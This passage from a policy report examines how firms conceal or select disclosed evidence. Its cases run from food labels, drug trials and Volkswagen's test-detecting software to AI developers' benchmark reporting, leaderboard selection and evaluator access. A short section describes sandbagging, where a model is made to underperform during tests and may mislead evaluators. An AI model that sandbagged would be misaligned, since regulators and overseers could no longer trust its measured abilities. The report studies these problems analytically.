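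### How far students resemble regulators

Undergraduates and online workers differ from the staff of a regulatory agency in ways that could matter a great deal. Agency staff include technical experts and have more than a few minutes to consider a submission. They can also ask the developer what else it tested, which no receiver in these experiments could do. They may know from past applications which results a complete submission contains, so they can notice a gap that an outsider would miss.

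Other findings suggest experience might not be enough. Many of Jin and colleagues' subjects played both roles, and were good at hiding low numbers as senders but still too trusting as receivers. An official who once prepared submissions for a company may therefore be easier to fool than one would hope. Jin and colleagues also cite work by Li and Schipper, whose subjects had trouble applying what they learned in one disclosure game to another with a different number of possible states. Similarly, skill at reading drug applications might not carry over to AI evaluations.

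Some evidence on professionals comes from medicine. Erlei and colleagues describe a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists made better decisions with an AI assistant when its signal was certain, but failed to revise their beliefs properly when it was uncertain. Endoscopists in a study by Reverberi and colleagues combined AI advice with their own judgement much as Bayes' rule requires. But these AI tools had nothing to gain from the doctors' decisions, and people who weigh such advice well can still overlook what an interested party has left out.

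The direction of the receivers' error probably generalizes to regulators better than its size does. Receivers erred in the same direction with five numbers and with ten, with silence and with selected evidence, and when the stakes were ten times higher. The size of the error depends on how many receivers take evidence at face value, which an agency can influence by choosing and training the people who read submissions, but a legislature has much less control over who its members are.

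## Field data from regulated industries

Outside the laboratory, a researcher can measure concealment only if someone else recorded the missing facts or the facts came out later. Even then, a firm may have omitted them because of cost, neglect or ignorance rather than strategy.

### Food labels before and after a mandate

Until 1994, American food manufacturers could mostly choose whether to print nutrition facts on their products. A new law then required nutrition facts on most foods. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings using labels and supermarket scanner data from before and after the change. Once every dressing had a label, he could see the nutrition facts that some manufacturers had chosen not to disclose.

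Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the fattier ones didn't. Unraveling had started but stopped early. Fat content varied widely among the unlabelled dressings, so makers of the leanest ones could have used a label to set them apart, but they didn't.

Cost may be part of the reason. Progressive Grocer's *Study* gives an estimate of $1.4 billion to $2.3 billion for changing about 250,000 food labels, or roughly $5,600 to $9,200 each. A label costs the same for a low-fat dressing as for a fatty one, so cost alone can't explain which dressings went unlabelled, but cost and strategy together can. The maker of a dressing only slightly leaner than the other unlabelled ones had little to gain from labelling it, as in the proprietary cost model, where middling companies don't find disclosure worth the cost.

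Sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly after the law took effect. Oklahoma Cooperative Extension Service's *A Market Evaluation of Salad Dressings* puts the drop for high-fat dressings at roughly 5 percent, based on a Cornell University news article.

The drop in sales of the fattiest dressings doesn't prove that shoppers had been naive about missing labels. Even shoppers who had correctly guessed the average fat content of unlabelled dressings would have learned from the labels that the fattiest ones were worse than they had assumed. If shoppers had been naive, they would have underestimated the fat in unlabelled dressings as a group, and the group would have lost sales overall. With skeptical shoppers, the leaner dressings in the group should have gained some of the sales that the fattiest lost.

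Sales data may also reflect only part of a mandate's effect. Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff note in *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?* that compulsory labels may at first change what manufacturers make more than what shoppers buy.

### Restaurant grades and a disputed result

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years before it required them to show customers the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. From January 1998, every restaurant received a grade card after its next inspection, with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card immediately, while others let restaurants decide for months whether to display it.

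*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the two arrangements using quarterly revenue from tax records and the results of every inspection, including those customers didn't see. The main sample contained 13,544 restaurants. The table shows the estimated changes from the period before grade cards.

| | Display required | Display optional |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection score | +4.40 points | +3.25 points |
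| Revenue with an A | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Revenue with a B | +0.7% | Not clearly different from an A |
| Revenue with a C | −1.0% | Not clearly different from an A |

Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its score. About a quarter of restaurants already had the equivalent of an A, according to the magazine Choices, and in theory they should have advertised it, but they had no standard way to do so. Jin and Leslie thought it remarkable that a standard format might be enough to move the market from no disclosure to nearly full disclosure.

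The cities where display was optional provide a rough test of customers' skepticism. Restaurants with a B or C could choose not to show their cards, and skeptical customers would have avoided restaurants without one. But these restaurants' revenue wasn't clearly lower than that of restaurants with an A. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers didn't know the rules, because news coverage had stressed that display was compulsory and hadn't explained that many cities left it optional. If so, customers failed to penalise missing cards because they didn't realise restaurants had a choice, rather than because they reasoned badly about a choice they knew of.

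Scores rose almost as much where display was optional. Unraveling might explain this, or restaurants might have expected their city to make display compulsory soon. Jin and Leslie don't treat the result as strong evidence either way. Their data don't record which restaurants displayed their cards.

Higher scores don't prove that kitchens were cleaner, since inspectors may have become more generous once a grade could damage a business. To rule this out, Jin and Leslie used hospital records and found that the grade cards had reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent. This became the study's best-known result. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the hospital result in 61 percent of the debates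 it identified.

Ho and colleagues found that Jin and Leslie's result on restaurant grade cards doesn't hold up. A few years before the cards were introduced, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single egg ranch, and it was fading when the cards came in. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, so they missed the peak in 1994, and much of their comparison group had not had the outbreak. In 1998 the rate of reported salmonella fell by about 20 percent in Los Angeles and by 41 percent in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

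Ho and colleagues also ran the original model on the other Southern California counties as if they had introduced grade cards in 1998, although none had. They still estimated a drop in admissions of about 24 percent from "compulsory display", compared with about 27 percent when they repeated the analysis for Los Angeles.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions did fall in Los Angeles relative to northern and central California. They accepted that the fall wasn't significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread to neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles. If the benefits had spread, they should have appeared first in Los Angeles and more gradually elsewhere.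 The estimated effect was instead equally large everywhere from the first quarter of 1998, so the outbreak seems a much better explanation.

Nobody in this exchange re-examined the findings on scores and revenue. But the hospital result was the main evidence that inspectors hadn't simply become more lenient, so it is now less clear what the higher scores mean. Inspectors' standards can shift. Jin and Leslie attribute the drop in scores right after the television broadcast to the inspectors, and the Transparency Policy Project reports that research by Ho found grade inflation in San Diego. The revenue figures still show that customers respond to a grade they can see.

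### Drug trials in the regulator's files

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to give the FDA the results of its trials, including the failed ones. Doctors mostly rely on what appears in medical journals. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, published in 2008 by Erick Turner and colleagues, compared the two records for 12 antidepressants. In 2022 Turner and a new group of colleagues repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants.

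| FDA's judgement of the trial | Published, in line with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older drugs: 38 positive | 37 | – | 1 |
| Older drugs: 36 negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Newer drugs: 15 positive | 15 | – | 0 |
| Newer drugs: 15 negative or questionable | 7 | 2 | 6 |

A doctor who read every published trial of the older drugs would have seen 51 trials, 48 of which (94 percent) looked positive. Of all the trials, published and unpublished, the FDA considered only 51 percent positive. The drugs still did better than a placebo in the FDA's data, but their average effect was 0.31 standard deviations, compared with 0.41 in the published trials.

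This comparison separates selection from neglect unusually well. Writing up a trial takes about as much work whether the drug succeeded or failed, so busy or careless researchers should have left out good and bad results at similar rates. Instead, all but one of the positive trials were published, compared with fewer than half of the others. The data don't show whether companies didn't submit their failed trials or journals rejected them. But journals' preferences can't easily explain the 11 trials that looked better in print than they had to the FDA, because authors decide which of their measurements to present as the main result.

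Reporting was better for the newer drugs. Authors openly published almost half of the unfavourable trials, compared with about a tenth before, and the exaggeration fell from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. A 2007 law had meanwhile required companies to register most trials in advance and post their results. It may well have helped, but four drugs and 15 unfavourable trials are too few to show how much.

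The same law makes it possible to count missing results without a regulator's confidential file, because a public register lists each trial before anyone knows its results. In 2020 DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* on 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results within the required year for 1,722 of them, or 40.9 percent, and late reports raised the share to about 64 percent. (Dai and colleagues, who cite the study to motivate their model of secret tests, misprint 1,722 as 722.)

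Many of the missing results seem to reflect neglect rather than an attempt to hide bad news. Drug companies, which have the most money at stake, were more likely to report on time than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. Concealment for profit would tend to produce the opposite pattern. The authorities also did little to discourage neglect. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but at the time of the study the government had never imposed one.

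Some companies have concealed important results. Dai and colleagues mention that Merck delayed releasing data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems, and that GSK hid evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could cause suicidal thoughts in teenagers. The Paxil evidence came out in legal filings. A register would show only that a result was missing, so a doctor couldn't tell from it whether a company had concealed the result or an academic had left the work unfinished.

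A doctor who sees that a trial's report is late faces a version of the problem in Dye's model, in which senders with bad news hide among senders with no news. The more often honest sponsors miss the deadline, the less anyone can infer from a late report. Enforcing the deadline on harmless trials would therefore make silence about dangerous ones more suspicious.

### Tests that somebody repeated

A company that cheats on the test itself leaves no gap in the record. Catching it requires measuring the same thing again under conditions the company didn't expect.

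In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Two were Volkswagens that had passed the official laboratory test. On the road they emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. In September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised the official test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. The company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

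Road emissions above the laboratory figure could have had an innocent cause, such as hills or cold weather, but software that detects a test could not. In Perez-Richet and Skreta's model of falsification, a bigger lie costs more. Once Volkswagen had written the software, however, cheating by a factor of 35 cost it hardly more than cheating by a factor of two, apart from the risk of being caught. A stricter laboratory limit would therefore have done little to deter cheating.

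Gujarat, an industrial state in India, requires many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state's regulator, that changed this for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The experiment assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

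Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particulates such as soot and dust, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a factory as within the limit when it wasn't. The factories then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, although the limit and the penalties hadn't changed.

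In the old reports, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Incompetence can't explain this, because careless auditors would make errors in both directions. Since the researchers assigned factories to the two systems at random, the difference between the systems can't come from cleaner factories choosing better auditors. But the experiment changed how auditors were assigned, how they were paid and how their work was checked all at once, so it doesn't establish which change mattered most. That makes it less useful to people designing rules for auditors of AI developers, since those people may be able to adopt only one of the three changes.

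The old auditors were a weak institution in the sense of Lipnowski and colleagues' model, because the factories could influence most of their reports. Yet the reports had continued for years, possibly because the regulator had no cheap way to find out how bad they were until someone measured the same chimneys again.

### Contracts with the terms blacked out

All these cases involve information that would look bad to a regulator or a customer. A company may also hide good news from its rivals, and American securities law leaves an unusual record of this. Companies with publicly traded shares must file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but they may black out terms, such as a price or a royalty rate, whose release would harm them competitively. Investors can see where a term has been removed but cannot read it.

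Verrecchia, who introduced proprietary costs into the theory of disclosure, studied these redactions with Weber in *Redacted Disclosure* (2006). They treat a redaction as a sign that a company expects disclosure to be costly, and find that shares of companies that redact cost more to trade, as one would expect if some traders know more than others. Boone, Floros and Johnson, in *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (2016), find that almost 40 percent of companies selling shares to the public for the first time redact something. Companies that redact sell their shares further below the price at which the shares then trade.

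A company that accepts a lower share price to keep a contract term secret may have reasons other than protecting itself from rivals. Disclosing a high price paid to a supplier, for example, might embarrass the managers or show other suppliers that they could ask for more. For many years the SEC's staff reviewed each request for secrecy, so companies at least had to argue that disclosure would cause competitive harm. Since 2019 companies have been able to redact first and explain only if the SEC asks, so a redaction may now be a weaker sign of proprietary cost than it was when Verrecchia and Weber wrote.

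Most disclosures to regulators don't mark where information has been withheld. When an AI developer leaves a result out of a report, there is usually no redaction to show that something is missing.

### Evidence sent to the writers of AI rules

Most of the comments that American agencies receive on proposed rules are public, so they record what companies and their opponents choose to tell officials about AI. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from 10 agencies. They removed duplicates and anything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract every source those comments cited.

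Companies in this sample cited fewer references than almost all other commenters, although the theory of information capture might predict that they would overwhelm officials with technical references. The table compares comments of equal length.

| Commenter | Citations per comment, relative to businesses |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 |
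| Trade associations | 1.7 |
| Businesses | 1.0 |
| Individuals | 0.6 |

Businesses mainly cited websites. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and civil society groups cited them more than three times as often. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at 3.3 times the businesses' rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations may divide the work, with the associations making the legal case. If so, an official who judged the industry by the companies' letters would underestimate how much evidence the industry supplies.

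Commenters of all types often cited their own work. About half of the businesses' comments did so, a share that wasn't reliably different from those of other groups. But just 38 of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis made 55 percent of all self-citations, and they included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it was in preprints, papers that hadn't yet gone through peer review, compared with 38.5 percent for universities. This is consistent with companies being the source of findings that outsiders haven't checked, although it is based on only 117 self-citations by businesses.

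Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture, but their method makes such capture hard to detect. Wagner was concerned about the sheer volume of material, whereas the study compares comments of equal length, which removes one of the main ways a wealthy commenter could overwhelm an agency. It also leaves out the reports and articles attached to the comments. The businesses' low score may partly reflect how the study sorts sources, since a technical report on a company's own site can count as a website. The count of self-citations has a similar weakness, because authors' affiliations are easier to trace for research articles than for web pages.

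Tran and colleagues also describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen the range of options before officials, because these groups cite every kind of source. The propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model, who passes on only genuine findings, could easily do the same. To tell him from an honest broker, one would have to know which way each cited study points and what else had been published on the question. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine how commenters used their sources.

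Readers of a public comment also cannot tell what its author kept back. Turner had the FDA's files and Duflo and colleagues had a second set of measurements, but nobody outside an AI company has a list of the tests it ran before it wrote to an agency. A company that cites little may have little to cite, may see no need to share what it has, or may be hiding something. How much the citations matter is also uncertain. Former EPA regulators surveyed by Topazian and colleagues said they valued comments that contained data. But Love's study of 854 federal rules, as described by Tran and colleagues, found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

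## What AI developers' published evaluations show and omit

Outsiders can compare what an AI company publishes with a checklist of what a reader would need to know, or retest its models, even if they don't have a list of the tests the company has run.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored the transparency of 13 developers of foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models that companies can build other products on. It covered 100 items, from the sources of developers' training data to their rules for users. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

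Companies tend to publish evaluations of what their models can do and what risks they pose. They disclose much less about how they ran those evaluations, often too little for an outsider to repeat them. None of the 13 companies adequately reports how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects skill or memorization.

The average in 2024 was 58, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) updated the items, set stricter standards for several of them and scored four companies for the first time. The evidence that companies are disclosing less is clearer on some individual items. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

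Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher than the six whose public information the team had to collect itself. Some of the difference therefore reflects how much effort a company put into the exercise, so a low score doesn't prove that a company is hiding something.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. If so, the incentive that drives unraveling ends partway. In the five-level example, every developer gained by separating itself from those just below, but a large AI company may gain nothing more once it has disclosed about as much as its main competitors.

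### Chemical and biological tests

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined individual tests in more detail than a broad index allows. Their paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, covers three model reports from the spring of 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared the reporting of each chemical or biological benchmark with STREAM, a reporting standard they had helped to write. The standard came out after the reports, so the companies couldn't have followed it.

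Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. Reports met fewer criteria for any single test. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. The best figure for Claude was 11 of 23, and for Gemini 5 of 19. These were among the most detailed reports available at the time, and some other companies had published no report for their main models.

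The table lists three of the items missing from every report, with the reasons that Reed and colleagues think developers may have had.

| Missing item | What a reader could learn from it | Possible reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| An example question and answer | What the test measures and how hard it is | It might help an attacker, or end up in training data |
| Full details of elicitation, meaning how the testers tried to get the best out of the model | Whether the model could have done better | They might help an attacker, or be commercially valuable |
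| The results that would have changed the developer's conclusion | Whether the test could have led to a different conclusion | The developer may prefer an overall judgement to fixed thresholds |

Developers may also not have thought of including these items. All of these reasons are plausible, and an outsider can't easily check any of them. Disclosing commercially valuable information has a proprietary cost, and as in the theory, a developer facing that cost may stay silent about good news as well as bad.

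Security concerns can't explain every omission. The Gemini report compared the model's scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with those of human experts, although expert scores were available from other sources. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (For one test, the experts had taken a harder version.) Readers of the original report could see that the model had improved on its predecessors, but not that it could match specialists.

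Omitting expert scores for virology made the model look less dangerous, which a developer facing a regulator might want. But the same report gave margins of error for its virology results, while the other two reports included expert scores but no margins of error. A company trying to hide something would have no obvious reason to be more careful than its rivals about margins of error. These differences fit a lack of shared reporting practices better than a deliberate strategy, though any particular omission could still have been deliberate.

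### What vendors tell public buyers

Documents alone rarely show why something is missing, so it helps to ask the people who write them. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues interviewed nine people from AI vendors and ten from public agencies, and studied 39 completed FactSheets. A FactSheet is a form with 23 open-ended questions that an alliance of American state and local governments asks vendors to fill in.

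Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 reported no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Others gave a number that nobody could check, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported results on a public dataset. Vendors were much better at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets earning the top score.

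The interviews give some direct evidence of motive. Several vendors saw the FactSheet as a chance to stand out from competitors, and one wanted as many people as possible to see it. The alliance publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry that works much like a marketplace. In response to a question about performance, one vendor reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent. That figure may be useful to a buyer, but it doesn't show whether the reports are accurate.

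The alliance requires vendors to submit a FactSheet to join, but it mainly checks whether the form is complete. A vendor with poor results, or none, can therefore write something vague instead of leaving a blank. The extremely skeptical buyers in Milgrom's model would take "high accuracy" without a number to mean the lowest accuracy those words allow. Real buyers may not reason that way. A finance specialist at one city said she didn't want technical detail, only to know how the product solved her problem.

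Some vendors may have had no results to withhold. Eight of the nine vendor representatives worked for companies with 50 employees or fewer, and a small company that builds on someone else's model may never have tested it properly. The finding may therefore not apply to OpenAI or Google, which employ teams of evaluators.

Private conversations sometimes produced better answers. One agency official said that a vendor had answered as well as it could because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it. This fits Farrell and Gibbons's idea of subversion, in which a second audience prevents honest communication with the first. Here the second audience is rivals and other customers, who can read a public form but can't hear a follow-up call.

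### One model, several scores

A model's score depends on how the tester ran the test, so even a precise number can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's report on o3 included the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find what went wrong in laboratory work. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. Both o3 and the earlier model o1 scored 59 percent, so o3 seemed no better.

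SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer. o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version had reached a ceiling, so it could no longer distinguish the two models. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it. Still, anyone who relied on the report would have missed a real increase in a dangerous skill.

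Scores are even more sensitive to the set-up when the model works as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task in many steps. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports whose scores for nominally the same model on the same programming benchmark differed by about ten points. The tests used different scaffolds, meaning the software around the model that gives it tools and tells it when to stop. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite.

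A reported success rate can depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets. A model that completes a task in 10 percent of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65 percent of the time. A developer could truthfully show customers the 65 percent figure and a regulator the 10 percent figure, though the higher one may be more relevant to the risk from a hacker who can keep trying.

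A reader can allow for this only if the developer reports how many attempts the model had, what they cost and which tools it could use. Moghadasi and Ghaderi checked whether 12 papers that introduced well-known benchmarks reported such details. On a scale from 0 to 1, the eight papers on agents averaged 0.38 and the four on simpler tests averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported the cost of running the model, and none fully identified the software environment it ran in. One person did all the scoring, so the exact averages could change with a second scorer.

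The papers in this small audit are a useful comparison group. They introduce tests, and most of their writers presumably had less to gain from a particular model's score than a developer does, yet the papers omit many of the same details that developers omit. A missing description of the set-up is therefore only weak evidence that a developer is hiding something, though it still prevents outsiders from checking the score.

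### The best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors enter a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only their preferred version's score.

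Singh and colleagues counted each developer's private versions in samples of the site's contests from January to March 2025. Meta had 27, all in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models. Google had 10, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for questions about images. The counts are probably too low, because they miss some of the Arena's specialized leaderboards.

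A score on the Arena is partly luck, because each model meets a limited number of voters. Suppose a developer enters N versions that are in fact equally good, and luck moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. If luck follows a normal distribution, the highest of the N scores will on average exceed the true one by

E(highest score) − true score = 10 × c(N)

where c(N) is the average of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

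| Versions tested | c(N) | Average overstatement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |

The first few extra versions add the most. Going from one version to three adds about 8 points, while going from 10 to 27 adds only about 5.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of a model without telling the organisers that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, roughly what a standard deviation of 10 would produce, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. A developer that published only the better copy would have gained four places.

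They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Luck could explain some of this gap, but the higher-scoring version probably did suit the voters better.

That possibility complicates the charge that the leaderboard is an illusion. Suppose the 27 versions differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck adds a standard deviation of 10 as before. The highest score will then be about 45 points above the average version's true score. About 36 of those points reflect a version that is better by the voters' standards, and the other 9 are luck. Choosing the best of several candidates is a normal part of developing a model. To correct a published score, a reader would need to know both how many versions there were and how much they differed in true quality.

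The 36 points may mean little outside the Arena, however. Testing more versions also gives a developer more visitors' questions to learn from. When Singh and colleagues trained a model with a large share of Arena data, it won 49.9 percent of comparisons on a similar test, up from 23.5 percent without such data, but it improved little on other tasks. They also point out that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one customers can use.

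The study has weaknesses. Most of its researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena. They could count other developers' private versions but couldn't see the scores, so they don't know how much Meta or Google gained. Their simulation is also hard to rely on for the size of the effect. The study reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another, although testing more versions should never lower the expected best score.

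Private testing also has legitimate uses, as Singh and colleagues accept, because it lets the public try models still in development. In December 2024, after Cohere complained that the site was showing its model to too few voters, the Arena's organisers published a policy in which they promised to show models at consistent rates. Singh and colleagues continued to find large differences. They argue for a limit on private versions and for the permanent publication of every score. A reader who saw all 27 scores could work out how far the best one stood out.

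### A search for the same thing across the industry

If developers often trained their models for particular tests or published only flattering results, a large collection of scores might show it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for this effect in 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their method places every model and benchmark on one scale, so they can estimate a model's ability from whichever tests it has taken.

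One study compared nine benchmarks on which at least one of eight large developers had publicly reported a score with ten on which none had. All nineteen dated from 2024 or later, to keep the two groups similar in difficulty. The same models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks than on the unreported ones. The best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals between two and three months of progress.

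Ho and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the gap by repeatedly dividing the benchmarks at random. Between 10 and 37 percent of the random divisions produced a gap at least as large, depending on which benchmark they used to fix the scale. They therefore found no statistically significant evidence that developers were training for the tests or reporting scores strategically.

With so few benchmarks, only a large effect would have been significant. On average, 22 percent of the random gaps were as large as the real one. If random gaps roughly follow a normal distribution, the real gap would have needed to be about 0.2 to 0.25 units, or more than four months of progress, to pass the usual significance test. The ten best models in the study were all within about 0.2 units of one another, so a gain large enough to move a developer from tenth place to first could fail to reach significance.

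The test is also poorly suited to detecting a company that reports only its best results. It averages over all developers, and it counts a benchmark as publicised if any of the eight had reported it even once. Suppose one company publishes scores only in mathematics and another only in programming, each because it does best there. Both subjects would count as publicised, so each company's strong scores would be mixed with its weak ones.

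Many of the scores came from Epoch AI, the research organisation where three of the five authors work, or from other outside sources. A poor result that a developer left out of its own report could therefore still be in the data. This makes the estimates of ability more reliable, but it also means the study doesn't directly compare what developers published with what they withheld. The team also avoided models heavily tuned for one benchmark, which are among the most likely cases of gaming. Google DeepMind paid for the work and employs the other two authors.

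The null result is compatible with what happened on the Arena, because selection can raise a score on one leaderboard without making models look much better on publicised benchmarks in general. The result is some evidence against the idea that published scores are badly inflated across the industry. None of the 38 benchmarks measures chemical or biological risks, so the result provides no evidence about them.

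### Why a developer might understate what a model can do

Developers have a reason to aim for high scores on the Arena, but a test of dangerous abilities can give them a reason to aim low. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that benchmarks will help decide which general-purpose models the European Union's AI Act treats as posing systemic risks. A high score may therefore bring extra duties or a delay. It may also alarm the public or show rivals what is possible.

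Selective reporting can also make a model look less dangerous. Suppose a test of dangerous knowledge has 33 questions, and the model has a 60 percent chance of answering each one correctly on each run, so it scores 60 percent on average. If the developer runs the test ten times, the highest score will average about 73 percent and the lowest about 47 percent. If the danger threshold is 50 percent, reporting only the lowest score would usually make the model appear to fall below it.

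Without making a false statement, a developer can make even a single test run misleading by giving the model fewer attempts or worse tools, using a version of the test that no longer separates strong models from stronger ones, or leaving out the scores of human experts. The details of elicitation would reveal much of this, but they are among the details that Reed and colleagues couldn't find in full in any of the three reports.

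A more deliberate method is sandbagging, in which a developer makes a model perform below its real ability during testing. Eriksson and colleagues, who reviewed about 100 publications on the flaws of benchmarks, cite research showing that developers could program models to do this. The research does not show that a developer has used sandbagging on a regulator.

The same review describes a related problem called safetywashing. Scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a developer can present a more capable model as a safer one. A regulator might then conclude from a better safety score that the risk had fallen, when the model had only become better at tests in general.

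None of the studies described here shows a developer deliberately understating a dangerous ability. The nearest cases are the virology scores for o3 and the missing expert scores for Gemini, which made the models look less capable than they were, or less capable compared with people. Each case has an innocent explanation. The studies weren't designed to determine whether the understatement was deliberate, which would require internal records of which tests the developer ran and why it chose the ones it published.

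Understating a model's abilities is in one way easier to expose than exaggerating them. If a developer reports that its model can't do something, an outsider who can use the model freely needs only one success to prove the report wrong. But a released model usually refuses dangerous requests, so this check works best for an evaluator such as CAISI that can test models with reduced safeguards. Such an evaluator can try harder than the developer did to get the model to do the task, although a model trained to underperform might still mislead both the evaluator and the developer's own staff.

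## Cases from 2026 on who controls disclosure

Outside evaluators can examine more than a developer's published results only if the developer gives them access, so the developer can influence which records they see, whom they talk to and what they publish. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated these terms with several evaluators, and some of the disagreements became public. Anthropic also kept a model from the British government's testers, and OpenAI took weeks to tell the Australian government about an incident. Both decisions were disputed.

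### Editorial control over embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer's offices. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and proposed such evaluators as one safeguard. He wanted them to be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access", and within days his company endorsed "editorial independence". In a letter published the same month, evaluators asked for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter.

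In October Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. By October 8 the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had reportedly progressed.

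Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

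Neither reply rules out that the companies had asked for more a week earlier. OpenAI's position was also less restrictive than its practice in June, when METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) disclosed at the time that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post. But a right to redact confidential information can give a company almost as much control as a right to approve if "confidential" covers everything that isn't already public.

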